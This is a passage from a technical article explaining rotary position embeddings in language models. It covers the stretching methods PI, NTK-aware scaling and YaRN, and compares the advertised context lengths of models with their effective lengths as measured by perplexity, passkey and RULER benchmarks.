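# Claimed and effective context length in language models with stretched rotary position embeddings

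## How rotary position embedding works and how it is stretched

The context length of a language model is the amount of text it can process at once, measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Training on long texts is expensive, so developers commonly train a model on short ones and adapt it to longer input afterwards. Most openly released models since 2022 mark the position of each token with rotary position embedding (RoPE), a scheme from 2021 that rotates vectors by an angle proportional to position. To stretch such a model, developers slow the rotation down and usually add a short round of further training. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (Li, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3.6 handles 262,000 tokens natively and about a million with an official setting that uses a stretching method called YaRN. Some developers have moved away from RoPE. Kimi K3, for example, has no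 explicit position encoding.

A stretched model will run on the longer input but may not be able to use all of it. In *RULER*, Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested 17 models on 13 synthetic tasks at lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. Qwen2 72B, with an advertised length of 128,000, averaged 94.1% at 32,000 tokens, 79.8% at 64,000 and 53.7% at 128,000. By the benchmark's pass mark, its usable length was 32,000, a quarter of the advertised figure. Llama 3.1 8B, Command-R-plus and Phi-3-medium had the same advertised and usable lengths. The arithmetic of the rotation partly explains this gap.

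### Queries, keys and rotated pairs

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention mixes information between tokens, using several parallel copies called heads. Within each head, the model computes a query, a key and a value vector from every token. To update a token, it takes the dot product of that token's query with its own key and the key of each earlier token, which gives one score per key. The softmax function converts these scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the token receives the weighted average of the values. Because the weights add up to one, an inflated score for one token reduces the weight of every other token.

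Word order plays no part in any of this. As Li shows, shuffling the input to plain attention merely shuffles the output in the same way. RoPE brings order in by rotating the queries and keys before the dot product. Take a head whose queries and keys have D coordinates, and group the coordinates into D/2 pairs, numbered from 0. Each pair is a point in a plane. For the token at position m, RoPE turns pair j through the angle m·θ_j, where

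θ_j = b^(−2j/D)

is the pair's frequency in radians per token. The constant b is the base, 10,000 in the original design. A pair's wavelength is the number of tokens it needs for a full turn:

λ_j = 2π/θ_j = 2π·b^(2j/D)

Pair 0 turns by one radian (57 degrees) per token and completes a full turn every 6.28 tokens. Each later pair turns more slowly than the one before it, by a constant ratio. Li compares the pairs to clocks running at different speeds, with the fast ones distinguishing neighbouring tokens and the slow ones registering position over long stretches of text.

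The point of rotating, as opposed to adding a position number to each token, is that absolute positions cancel in the score. The dot product of two vectors in a plane depends only on their lengths and the angle between them. Rotation leaves the lengths alone. If the query turns by m·θ and the key by n·θ, the angle between them changes by (m − n)·θ, and m and n appear nowhere else. Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, write out the sum over all pairs. In a slightly shortened notation it is

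a(m − n) = Σ_j [ A_j·cos((m − n)·θ_j) + B_j·sin((m − n)·θ_j) ]

If the query's coordinates in pair j are q and q′ and the key's are k and k′, then A_j = qk + q′k′ and B_j = qk′ − q′k. The score is therefore a sum of waves that vary with the distance between the two tokens, and the tokens' content sets the height of each wave. The same query and key, 100 tokens apart, get the same score at the start of a book as at the end.

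### What goes wrong beyond the original length

The formula sets no maximum distance. *YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023) notes that a relative scheme like this ought to carry over to longer texts, calls its failure to do so surprising, and explains the failure in terms of wavelengths. Suppose the original length, meaning the longest sequence in the model's pretraining, is 4,096 tokens. A pair with a wavelength of 100 rotates about 40 times within that length, so a distance of 5,000 gives it an angle that training has covered many times. A pair with a wavelength of 54,000 rotates only 27 degrees. Distances beyond 4,096 then give it angles that never occurred in training, so the model's weights were never adjusted for the scores at those angles. *RoVE* (2026) makes the same distinction and identifies the pairs that never complete a turn within the original length as the main source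 of errors beyond it.

Peng and colleagues presume, without testing it directly, that models exploit a difference between slow and fast pairs. Within the original length, a slow pair has a different angle at each distance, so a network could read absolute position from it. Fast pairs repeat their angles too often for that and carry only relative position.

A few unfamiliar rotation angles ruin the model's whole output, not just its use of distant text. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model with an original length of 2,048 that is asked a question at position 3,000. As one would expect, it fails to use evidence at position 0, but it also fails to use evidence at position 2,900, only 100 tokens back. The perplexity of LLaMA 7B, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rises from 7.20 at 2,048 tokens to above 1,000 at 4,096, about the level of an untrained model.

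Chen and colleagues argue that a sum of this many waves can stay small over one range of distances and grow enormous outside it. They drew random points between −1 and 1 over distances from 0 to 2,048 and fitted the score formula to them by least squares, using the 128 coordinates of a LLaMA head. The fitted curve stayed small within that range but climbed past 8,000 outside it. Scores of that size for distant keys would take nearly all the softmax weight, leaving almost none for the evidence 100 tokens back. The fit did not use queries or keys from a trained model. Chen and colleagues also report that penalizing large coefficients keeps the curve within bounds outside the range, so the formula allows such large scores but does not make them inevitable.

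*Jet-Long* (2026) lists a second possible cause alongside unseen angles, which it calls attention diffusion. The total attention weight is fixed, so as the number of keys grows, the weight spreads more thinly over irrelevant ones. Slowing the rotation does not prevent this.

### Slowing the rotation

All the stretching methods start from the scale factor s, the target length divided by the original length. Position interpolation (PI), the proposal of Chen and colleagues, is the simplest. It replaces each position m by

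m/s

before the rotation. That is the same as dividing every frequency by s. With s = 2, position 4,000 gets the angles that position 2,000 used to have, and no distance within the target length exceeds the range covered in training. (The YaRN paper misprints the rule in its equation 9, as s·m, which would speed the rotation up. Its appendix has the correct form.)

PI helps even before further training. LLaMA 7B, stretched with PI from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens, had a perplexity of 16.1 at that point and 6.95 after 1,000 training steps. Training on longer texts without changing the rotation works far less well. After 10,000 steps, the model could retrieve a hidden number from no more than 2,560 tokens back, while the PI models could do so across their whole target length after 200 steps. Chen and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the error of an interpolated score that is about 600 times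 smaller than the known bound for an extrapolated one. But these are worst-case bounds, and Peng and colleagues judge them insufficient for predicting how a stretched model behaves.

PI also slows the fast pairs, which did not need slowing, and this shrinks the difference in their angles between neighbouring tokens by a factor of s. Performance on short texts suffers. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a short passage, Chen and colleagues measured 76.1% for the original LLaMA 7B, 73.2% after stretching to 8,192 tokens, 69.8% at 16,384 and 64.7% at 32,768. They suspect that the task depends on close attention to word order. Some of the loss may come from the texts used for the extra training, since a model stretched to 8,192 on a different corpus scored 75.5%. But the choice of texts is a harder way to explain the steady decline with s on a single corpus. *RoPE at the End of Its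 Rope* (2026) summarises a later, consistent result from Wu and colleagues (2026), that slowing all frequencies can help where the relevant distance grows with the input but can hurt retrieval at a fixed distance and precise local alignment.

NTK-aware scaling spreads the slowing unevenly. It first appeared in a Reddit post, and Peng and colleagues later wrote it up. The name refers to the neural tangent kernel, a theory of how networks learn, from which the method borrows one observation: networks have trouble learning fine detail when their inputs lack high-frequency components. PI takes exactly those components away. The remedy is to leave the fastest pair as it is, slow the slowest by the full factor s, and let the rest fall in between, all by changing the base. The slowest pair has the number D/2 − 1 and so a wavelength proportional to b^((D−2)/D). Requiring the new base b′ to make that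 wavelength s times longer gives

b′^((D−2)/D) = s·b^((D−2)/D), and hence b′ = b·s^(D/(D−2))

Pair j then slows by a factor of s^(2j/(D−2)), which is 1 for pair 0 and s for the last pair. Some pairs in between would have to slow by the full factor s to stay within their trained angles, but they slow by less. The usable window is therefore shorter than its nominal length, and users have to set s higher than the extension factor they want.

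"NTK-by-parts" decides pair by pair. It counts the turns that a pair makes within the original length L,

r_j = L/λ_j

and compares the count with two limits, α and β. Below α turns the method divides the frequency by s, as PI does. Above β it leaves the frequency alone. In between it blends the two with a weight γ that rises in a straight line from 0 to 1:

γ_j = (r_j − α)/(β − α)

θ′_j = (1 − γ_j)·θ_j/s + γ_j·θ_j

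Peng and colleagues recommend α = 1 and β = 32 for the Llama family, values they found by experiment. The lower limit has a clear meaning, since a pair that completes less than one turn in training can reach angles absent from training when the context is longer. The upper limit has no such derivation, and Li warns against assuming that the two values hold for every model.

YaRN is NTK-by-parts plus one change to attention. It divides every score by a temperature t before the softmax, where

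√(1/t) = 0.1·ln(s) + 1

For s above 1 this makes t smaller than 1, so the scores grow and the weights concentrate on fewer tokens. The software multiplies both the rotated query and the rotated key by √(1/t), the attention factor, which adds no computation. Peng and colleagues fitted the formula to the values that gave the lowest perplexity at various s, using LLaMA models of four sizes without further training. At s = 8, where the formula gives an attention factor of 1.208, they checked it on 896 documents of 16,000 tokens each. The best value varied little between documents or from the start of a text to its end.

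### Llama 2, pair by pair

Llama 2, for example, has heads of 128 coordinates, a base of 10,000 and an original length of 4,096 tokens. The coordinates in each head form 64 pairs, numbered 0 to 63. Stretching the original length by a factor of s = 32 gives a target of 131,072 tokens, which is what "128K" usually means.

| Pair | Wavelength (tokens) | Turns in 4,096 tokens | Slowed by PI | Slowed by NTK-aware scaling | Slowed by YaRN |
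|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.28 | 652 | 32× | 1× | 1× |
| 20 | 112 | 36.7 | 32× | 3.0× | 1× |
| 21 | 129 | 31.7 | 32× | 3.2× | 1.01× |
| 30 | 471 | 8.7 | 32× | 5.2× | 3.7× |
| 45 | 4,080 | 1.004 | 32× | 11.9× | 31.9× |
| 46 | 4,712 | 0.87 | 32× | 12.6× | 32× |
| 63 | 54,410 | 0.075 | 32× | 32× | 32× |

YaRN leaves the frequencies of pairs 0 to 20 unchanged, because each of these pairs makes more than 32 turns within the original length. It divides the frequencies of pairs 46 to 63 by 32, and it gives pairs 21 to 45 a weighted average of their original and divided frequencies. No pair after pair 45 completes a turn in training, and later work calls this boundary the critical dimension. For pair 30, the divided frequency gets three quarters of the weight, but the pair turns only 3.7 times slower because the original frequency is 32 times larger. YaRN also multiplies both queries and keys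 by an attention factor of 1.35, which multiplies every attention score by 1.81.

PI treats the last 18 pairs as YaRN does. Pair 63 would make 2.4 turns over 131,072 tokens if left alone, but both methods limit it to the 27 degrees it covered in training. The methods differ on the other 46 pairs, which PI also slows by a factor of 32. Pair 0 then moves 1.8 degrees per token instead of 57, and its wavelength grows from 6 tokens to 201. Pair 20's wavelength grows from 112 tokens to about 3,600. A model whose weights were trained at the original speeds then has to distinguish adjacent tokens by a thirty-second of the original angle.

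In the NTK-aware column, the new base is about 338,000, and some middle pairs still turn further than they did in training. Pair 46 is slowed 12.6 times but makes 2.2 turns over the target length, while training covered only 0.87 of a turn.

Even PI produces some angles that the model did not see in pretraining. Positions are whole numbers, so 4,096 tokens give a pair at most 4,096 distinct angles, and with s = 2 every odd position falls between two old ones. Wu, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models from a Distributional Perspective*, examined the effect of this in Llama 2 7B. They divided the circle into 360 one-degree intervals, counted how often each pair landed in each interval over 4,096 positions, and compared the counts with those for 8,192 positions, with and without PI. In some pairs, PI filled intervals that had been empty in pretraining,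 and leaving the rotation unchanged disturbed the counts less. In others, PI disturbed them less. They then chose the less disturbing option for each pair. After fine-tuning at 16,384 tokens, their model averaged 30.1 on LongBench-E, a collection of long-document tasks, against 28.9 for PI and 28.7 for YaRN. The gain is small, but it suggests that YaRN's method of choosing which pairs to slow, with limits of 1 and 32 turns, could be improved.

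### Fixed and dynamic scaling

Each of these methods needs a value for s, and there are two ways to supply it. With fixed scaling, s is the target length divided by the original length, whatever the input. A model set up for 131,072 tokens then runs on slowed pairs even when the prompt is a single sentence. Dynamic scaling recomputes s from the current length l of the text,

s = max(1, l/L)

so the rotation stays as it was in training until the text outgrows the original length, and slows gradually from there. The difference is visible on short inputs. Peng and colleagues measured a perplexity of 4.05 for the original LLaMA 7B at 2,048 tokens. Fixed YaRN with s = 16 and no further training raised it to 4.61, and dynamic YaRN left it at 4.05.

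To save work, inference software stores the keys of earlier tokens, usually after rotating them. When dynamic scaling changes s, every stored key has the wrong rotation. A correct implementation either stores the keys before rotation and reapplies the rotation whenever s changes, or fixes s for the whole session.

Dynamic scaling needs no retraining, so it also allows a direct test of the unseen-angle explanation. In *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained small models of 345 million parameters on sequences of 8,000 tokens and tested them on three tasks: finding one hidden fact, finding one among decoys, and following a chain of variable assignments. The model with ordinary attention and RoPE scored 100%, 99% and 42% at 8,000 tokens and zero on all three at 16,000. With the same weights and dynamic YaRN switched on, it scored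 99%, 93% and 21% at 16,000. At 128,000 tokens, it scored 44% and 39% on the two retrieval tasks and 1% on the variable assignments.

If changing the rotation raises a model's score from zero, that is strong evidence that unseen angles were doing damage. It doesn't isolate their effect, because YaRN also sharpens attention. Another model from the same experiments shows that unseen angles cannot be the only cause of failure. It used a variant of RoPE that doesn't rotate the slow pairs, so those pairs cannot reach an unseen angle. This model also did well on the retrieval tasks at 16,000 tokens (99% and 92%), but its scores fell to 75% and 4% at 32,000 and to zero at 128,000.

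### Four lengths

Discussions often use "context length" for several different quantities. The original length is the longest sequence in pretraining, before any stretching. The fine-tuning length is the longest sequence in the further training after stretching. The claimed length is the one the developers advertise. The effective length is the longest input at which the model still meets a stated threshold on a stated test.

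These lengths can all differ for one model. Peng and colleagues stretched Llama 2 by a factor of 32 from its original length of 4,096 tokens, fine-tuned it on segments of 65,536 tokens, and present the result as a model for 131,072 tokens. *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes these lengths in its notation and says the scale factor s can "theoretically" extend a model from its original length to s times that length. The extended length follows from how the rotation angles are scaled, and doesn't establish what the model can do with a text that long.

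Only the effective length comes from testing the model, and it depends on the test and the threshold for passing. In 2023, Chen and colleagues tried to measure it by hiding a number at 32 evenly spaced distances and making ten attempts at each. They took the effective length to be the largest distance up to which the model succeeded at least 20% of the time. Peng and colleagues used a threshold of 80% for a similar test, so a model that finds the number 30% of the time would pass the first test but fail the second. Hsieh and colleagues set their threshold at the score of another model, Llama 2 7B, at 4,000 tokens. Chance can also affect the result when there are only ten attempts at each distance. One of Chen and colleagues' models, stretched to 32,768 tokens, had an effective length of 32,768 after 400 steps of fine-tuning, 18,432 after 600 and 32,768 again after 800.

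### Perplexity, passkeys and needles

Perplexity, the oldest of the common measures, is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of the probabilities a model assigns to each successive token in a text. A value of 7 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. Perplexity depends on the text, so comparisons make sense only on the same documents. For long inputs, researchers usually slide a window of the chosen length along each document, 256 tokens at a time in the PI and YaRN experiments, and check whether a longer window lowers perplexity. In Chen and colleagues' tests on a set of books, the perplexity of their LLaMA 7B with a 32,768-token window fell from 7.23 with 2,048 tokens of context to 6.77 with the full window.

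Most tokens can be predicted from the few hundred before them, so a model can score well on perplexity while making little use of anything further back. *Thus Spake Long-Context Large Language Model* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes weak extrapolation, in which a model merely keeps its perplexity steady at greater lengths, from strong extrapolation, in which it keeps its performance on real long-context tasks. Its example of weak extrapolation is StreamingLLM, which retains only the first few tokens and a recent window. Perplexity under StreamingLLM stays flat over very long texts, but the model may still be unable to answer questions about them. Conversely, Peng and colleagues found that the perplexity of Code Llama 13B rose beyond 100,000 tokens, although the model could still retrieve a hidden number at 128,000.

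The passkey test, devised by Amirkeivan Mohtashami and Martin Jaggi in 2023, measures that kind of retrieval directly. The prompt opens with a statement that important information is hidden in irrelevant text. A few filler sentences about green grass and blue sky then repeat until the text reaches the desired length, interrupted once by a line that contains a random five-digit pass key and an instruction to remember it. The prompt ends with a question asking for the key. The tester varies the length of the filler and the position of the key and counts correct answers. Since the key is random, a model cannot answer from what it learned in training, so a correct answer proves that information travelled from the key's position to the end of the text. It proves little else, because nothing in the filler resembles the key and the final question repeats the wording of the line that contains it.

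Needle-in-a-haystack tests, which Gregory Kamradt popularised later the same year, use more natural filler. The haystack is a series of Paul Graham's essays, and the needle is an unrelated sentence that the tester inserts at a chosen depth. Results are usually plotted on a grid of input length against depth, which shows whether a model misses facts in the middle of a text more often than at its ends. The model still only has to find a single statement, and the question repeats most of its wording. Nearly all the models that Hsieh and colleagues tested were close to perfect on both the passkey test and the plain needle test, including Qwen2 72B and the others with a usable length of 32,000 tokens.

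## NTK-aware scaling on LLaMA 7B: a window that ends before its nominal limit

NTK-aware scaling gives a model a usable window shorter than s times its original length. An experiment by Peng and colleagues on LLaMA 7B, whose original length is 2,048 tokens, shows how much shorter. They applied each stretching method at several values of s, without further training, and measured perplexity on ten documents of at least 128,000 tokens each from Proof-pile, a collection of mathematical writing. The unstretched model had a perplexity of 4.05 at 2,048 tokens.

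| s | Method | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,192 | 16,384 | 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | PI | 4.36 | 3.90 | | | |
| 2 | NTK-aware | 4.08 | 5.97 | | | |
| 2 | YaRN | 4.07 | 3.67 | | | |
| 4 | PI | 7.09 | 6.39 | 6.18 | | |
| 4 | NTK-aware | 4.27 | 3.84 | >10 | | |
| 4 | YaRN | 4.19 | 3.77 | 3.65 | | |
| 8 | PI | >10 | >10 | >10 | >10 | |
| 8 | NTK-aware | 4.64 | 4.27 | 4.24 | >10 | |
| 8 | YaRN | 4.37 | 3.95 | 3.81 | 3.33 | |
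| 16 | PI | >100 | >100 | >100 | >100 | >100 |
| 16 | NTK-aware | 5.23 | 5.02 | 5.22 | 6.85 | >10 |
| 16 | YaRN | 4.61 | 4.24 | 4.18 | 3.66 | 3.45 |

The last figure in each row is the perplexity at the nominal limit. With NTK-aware scaling at s = 4, the model had a perplexity of 3.84 at 4,096 tokens, so it was making some use of the extra context. At 8,192 tokens, its nominal limit, perplexity was above 10. The same happened at s = 8, and at s = 16 perplexity was already rising at half the nominal length. At s = 2 perplexity at the limit was lower, at 5.97, but still far worse than YaRN's 3.67.

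PI's perplexity never jumps as the text grows, but at s = 8 and above it exceeds 10 at every length, even at 2,048 tokens, where the model needed no stretching. One would expect this from a method that also slows the fast-rotating pairs. YaRN's perplexity keeps falling as the text grows, up to the nominal limit, at every s.

Peng and colleagues also tested NTK-by-parts, which uses YaRN's frequencies without its sharpened attention. At s = 4 it scored 4.11 at 8,192 tokens, where NTK-aware scaling scored above 10. Neither method sharpens attention, so the difference must come from the frequencies. But at s = 16, NTK-by-parts scored above 10 from 8,192 tokens onwards, although all its slow pairs stayed within their trained angles. Adding only sharpened attention to NTK-by-parts lowered the score at 32,768 tokens to 3.45. Some of the rise under NTK-aware scaling at s = 16 may therefore have the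 same cause as the failure of NTK-by-parts, rather than coming from unseen angles.

After fine-tuning, the NTK-aware model still failed, but at a longer context length. Peng and colleagues trained the s = 16 models for 400 steps on book segments of 32,000 tokens. The NTK-aware model then scored 3.21 at 16,384 tokens and 8.49 at 32,768, while PI went from 3.97 to 3.57 and YaRN from 3.09 to 2.77. The YaRN paper describes fine-tuning with NTK-aware scaling as inferior to fine-tuning with PI, but in these results NTK-aware scaling was better at four of the five lengths and worse only at the longest.

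### The pair that runs out first

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws of RoPE-based Extrapolation*, trace the early failure to a particular place in the list of rotated pairs. Pair j completes a full turn in training if its wavelength is no longer than the original length L. Solving for j gives

j ≤ (D/2)·log_b(L/2π)

For LLaMA 7B, with D = 128, b = 10,000 and L = 2,048, the right-hand side is 40.2. Pairs 0 to 40 complete a turn in training and pairs 41 to 63 do not. Liu and colleagues count coordinates, two to a pair, and call the result the critical dimension:

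d_extra = 2·⌈(D/2)·log_b(L/2π)⌉ = 82

The brackets mean rounding up. For Llama 2, with its original length of 4,096, the critical dimension is 92.

NTK-aware scaling slows each pair more than the one before it, so it slows pair 41 the least of the pairs that need slowing. In pretraining, pair 41 had a wavelength of 2,294 tokens and turned through at most 321 degrees. At s = 4 it slows by a factor of only 2.46, so it passes 321 degrees at about 5,050 tokens and reaches 521 degrees at the nominal limit of 8,192. Pairs 42 to 62 also leave their trained range before that limit, each a little later than the one before. Only pair 63 stays within its range, whereas PI and YaRN keep all 23 slow pairs within theirs.

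Liu and colleagues take the new wavelength of that first slow pair as the limit of the stretched model:

T = 2π·b′^(d_extra/D)

Substituting the NTK-aware base for b′ gives

T = 2π·b^(d_extra/D)·s^(d_extra/(D−2))

which for LLaMA 7B is about 2,294·s^0.65. Doubling s lengthens the window by 57%. The limit is slightly generous, because pair 41 covered only 89% of a turn in training and so meets its first new angles a little before T. In their survey, Liu, Li and colleagues contrast this power law with the dynamic NTK scaling in Hugging Face's widely used software library, which by default treats the limit as proportional to the base.

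### Calculated limits and measured failures

Neither paper compares this formula with the perplexities of the stretched LLaMA 7B. The comparison below is a new calculation from the published formula and figures.

| s | Nominal limit | Calculated limit | Last test below it | First test above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,096 | 3,600 | 4.08 at 2,048 | 5.97 at 4,096 |
| 4 | 8,192 | 5,700 | 3.84 at 4,096 | >10 at 8,192 |
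| 8 | 16,384 | 8,900 | 4.24 at 8,192 | >10 at 16,384 |
| 16 | 32,768 | 13,900 | 5.22 at 8,192 | 6.85 at 16,384 |

In all four cases perplexity is fairly steady below the calculated limit and clearly worse above it, and the larger increases occur further past it. The two mild rises, to 5.97 and 6.85, occur 14% and 18% past the limit, and every perplexity above 10 occurs at least 45% past it. The results at s = 16 also count against a simpler rule, that the usable length is about half the nominal length. Half the nominal length was usable at s = 8 but not at s = 16. The formula predicts that the usable share shrinks as s grows, from 88% of the nominal length at s = 2 to 43% at s = 16.

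This test is still coarse because the tested lengths double from one column to the next, so a formula that was wrong by a quarter could pass at most values of s. Liu and colleagues also stated their theorem for models fine-tuned at the original length with the new base, and these models had no fine-tuning. The argument about unseen angles still applies, but an untuned model has also not adapted to the changed rotation speeds of pairs whose angles all appeared in training. That may be why perplexity at s = 16 had stopped improving by 8,192 tokens, well below the calculated limit.

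The fine-tuned model is harder to explain with the theory. Under Liu and colleagues' extended theorem, which covers training on longer texts, the limit is the training length for any base below a critical value. For LLaMA 7B trained at 32,768 tokens, that value is about 825,000, and the NTK-aware base at s = 16 is about 167,000. Perplexity should therefore have stayed low up to 32,768 tokens, but it was 8.49 at that length. Perhaps 400 steps were too few for the middle pairs to learn their new angles, but the published figures are not enough to tell.

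A similar failure appears at a much larger scale factor. Wu, Zhao and Zheng (2024), in *An Efficient Recipe for Long Context Extension via Middle-Focused Positional Encoding*, reproduce results for LLaMA 7B models with a target of 128,000 tokens. The models were trained with PoSE, which uses short texts with gaps in their position numbers to expose the model to long distances with less compute. Between 64,000 and 96,000 tokens, perplexity on books rose from 14.8 to 29.5 with NTK-aware scaling and from 10.4 to 10.8 with YaRN.

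### Tests on Llama 2

Liu and colleagues tested their theorem on Llama 2 7B and 13B. They raised the base by different amounts, fine-tuned each model for 1,000 steps at the original 4,096 tokens and measured perplexity on books at up to 100,000 tokens. Each model worked up to a clear breaking point, which rose with the base and was close to the calculated limit. They report a similar match for a 70B model at up to 32,000 tokens. They plot the agreement without giving an average error, but another of their experiments allows a numerical check. For a base of 1,000,000, the formula gives a limit of 129,000 tokens. A Llama 2 7B model with that base, fine-tuned at 16,000 tokens, had a perplexity of 7.07 at 128,000 tokens and 76.8 at 256,000.

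Code Llama, which Meta made from Llama 2 with the same base and training length, is an independent case. Peng and colleagues measured a perplexity of 2.54 for its 7B version at 98,304 tokens and 2.71 at 131,072, so perplexity began to rise at about the expected point, though gently.

Two interventions support the claim that the slow pairs cause the breakdown in perplexity. In the first, Liu and colleagues capped the position number at 4,096 for the last 36 coordinates of Llama 2 7B, so the slow pairs could not reach new angles. Attention scores became much steadier, apart from an outlier in one head, and the model performed better on longer text. In the second, they deleted those 36 coordinates and fine-tuned the rest of the model at the original length. The trimmed model extrapolated beyond 20,000 tokens, far further than a model fine-tuned with all its coordinates.

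*Beyond Real* (2025) offers some indirect support. In models with 376 million and 776 million parameters, it compares ordinary RoPE with a variant that computes an additional attention score from each rotated query and key. With NTK scaling fixed at a factor of 4, perplexity started to rise at the same length for both designs but rose more slowly for the variant. The length at which the rise starts seems to depend on the frequencies, which the two designs share.

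The exact location of the boundary is less certain. LongRoPE2, a later stretching method, puts it some pairs earlier than the formula does. Li warns against using the formula as a hard limit across models, because the training data, the behaviour of individual heads and the task all affect the effective length.

### Setting s above the wanted extension

Peng and colleagues write that users of NTK-aware scaling usually have to find the best base by trial. The formula gives a starting point for how far s should exceed the intended extension factor. With LLaMA 7B, s has to be about 7 instead of 4 to reach 8,192 tokens, and about 59 instead of 16 to reach 32,768. Raising s also increases perplexity on short texts. As s went from 2 to 16, NTK-aware perplexity at 2,048 tokens rose from 4.08 to 5.23.

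Developers were already leaving a wide margin between nominal and effective context. Peng and colleagues list Code Llama at s = 88.6, nominally 363,000 tokens, with an effective context of about 100,000. Lu, Yan and colleagues (2024) compared stretching methods on Llama 2 7B in *A Controlled Study on Long Context Extension and Generalization in LLMs*. They found that the standard scale factor harmed their fine-tuned models, especially on shorter texts, and searched a grid of values for a better one.

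The need for a margin also explains conflicting reports about dynamic scaling. A dynamic method recomputes s as the text grows, so any text longer than the original length is exactly at the nominal limit. NTK-aware scaling performs poorly at that limit, where Peng and colleagues measured a perplexity of 5.97 at 4,096 tokens and above 10 from 8,192 onwards. They also write that dynamic NTK works "exceptionally well" without fine-tuning, but the experiment they cite tested dynamic PI and dynamic YaRN, not dynamic NTK. Liu and colleagues found that dynamic NTK kept Llama 2 working up to 16,000 tokens, but they used a rule from Alibaba's Qwen models that multiplies the base by 3 at twice the original length and by 7 at four times. At 16,384 tokens, that rule gives a calculated limit of about 19,000.

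A higher original base makes the shortfall larger. *CoPE* (2026) applies the critical dimension to Llama 3 8B, which has a base of 500,000 and an original length of 8,192, and finds that the last 29 of its 64 pairs never complete a turn, compared with the last 23 in LLaMA 7B. The first of these slow pairs is number 35, and NTK-aware scaling slows it less than the first slow pair in LLaMA 7B. If the formula carries over to this base, stretching Llama 3 8B by a factor of 16 would give a usable window of about 38,000 tokens, compared with a nominal 131,072.

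### How large the base must be

A base that keeps perplexity low may still be too small for the model to retrieve information from the text. Liu and colleagues found that lowering the base also helped extrapolation. With a base of 500, every pair completes a turn within 4,096 tokens, so longer texts introduce no new angles, and perplexity rises slowly with no breaking point. They suggested that such a model might extrapolate without limit. In their appendix, however, which covers long-document tasks of up to 16,000 tokens, the base-500 model scored zero on a task that requires recalling a topic from a long conversation. Models with bases from 80,000 to 1,000,000 scored between 29% and 38% on the same task.

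Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length*, call this a superficial long-context ability and explain it with a different property of the rotation. Attention should give a higher score to a key that resembles the query than to a random key. Suppose that the coordinates of queries and keys are independent with the same variance σ², and that the similar key is the query plus some noise with mean zero. At distance m, its expected advantage over a random key is then 2σ² times

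B(m) = Σ_j cos(m·θ_j)

For a head with 64 pairs, the sum of cosines B(m) is 64 at distance 0, where every cosine is 1. It shrinks as the pairs rotate, and where it is negative, a random key scores higher on average than a similar one. Men and colleagues define the minimum base for a given length as the smallest base that keeps B(m) from going negative at any distance within that length. Their numerical results are 84,000 for 8,000 tokens, 640,000 for 32,000 and 7.8 million for 128,000.

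The rules for choosing a base give very different values for stretching Llama 2 from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens. NTK-aware scaling gives 83,000, Liu and colleagues' formula for the smallest sufficient base gives about 192,000, and Men and colleagues' minimum is 640,000. Men and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B at 32,000 tokens with a range of bases and tested it on Long-eval, where the model must return the number from one of many near-identical lines in the prompt. Perplexity hardly varied with the base, but accuracy on Long-eval fell markedly when the base was below their calculated minimum. Perplexity was best at a base of 200,000, close to the value from Liu and colleagues' formula, yet accuracy at that base was very low.

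They also compared two ways of stretching Llama 2 to 32,000 tokens that avoid unseen angles. The first used a base of 5 million. The second divided the frequencies of pairs 44 to 63 by 8, as PI does, and those of the faster pairs by less. After training at 32,000 tokens, the first model scored 27% on Long-eval at 30,000 tokens and the second scored zero. B(m) went negative at 2,554 distances under the second method and at none under the first. So avoiding unseen angles is not enough for retrieval.

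The minimum base is not a sharp boundary, though. It is 16,000 for 2,000 tokens and 27,000 for 4,000 tokens, so LLaMA 7B and Llama 2 7B, which both have a base of 10,000, fall below it even at their original lengths. Among the Llama 2 7B models fine-tuned at 4,096 tokens, the one that did best on Liu and colleagues' topic-recall task had a base of 160,000, about half of Men and colleagues' minimum for 16,000 tokens. Men and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose, since a model with many layers can pass information along in steps, reaching further than any single layer.

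In *Rotary Positional Embeddings as Phase Modulation*, Feilong Liu (2026) draws the opposite conclusion about depth, arguing that deeper models need larger bases because misalignment in the slowest pair multiplies from layer to layer. Liu calculates a minimum base of 579,000 for 32 layers and 32,000 tokens, near Men and colleagues' figure. But Liu compares published configurations without training any models, and classes LLaMA 7B as unstable at its own original length. Men and colleagues found nearly the same effective length in a 2B and a 7B model with a base of 10,000, but this is weak evidence about depth because the smaller model was a narrower version of a 7B architecture.

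More recent results suggest that the right base depends on the training and the task. *Training Long-Context Vision-Language Models Effectively with Generalization Beyond 128K Context* (2026) reports extending Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model for text and images, from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. The NTK-aware rule raises its base from 1 million to 4 million. In a comparison of 2, 4 and 8 million, moderate increases improved long-context performance or left it unchanged, and the developers kept 4 million. They may have needed no extra margin because training at the full target length covers the middle pairs' new angles. *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE* (2026) concludes from small models trained on synthetic tasks that the best base depends on the task. In some cases, every tested base above or below 10,000 did better than 10,000 itself, as in Liu and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments.

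## RULER: claimed and effective length in 17 models

In 2023, developers of open models advertised context lengths of 8,000, 65,000 and 84,000 tokens, but there was no standard way to check these figures. *How Long Can Open-Source LLMs Truly Promise on Context Length?* (2023), by LMSYS Org, the research group behind the Chatbot Arena website, was an early attempt. The group wanted to know whether MPT-7B-storywriter could use its 84,000 tokens as well as OpenAI's ChatGPT used its 16,000. It was also releasing its own stretched model, LongChat, and needed a quick way to test whether the stretching had worked.

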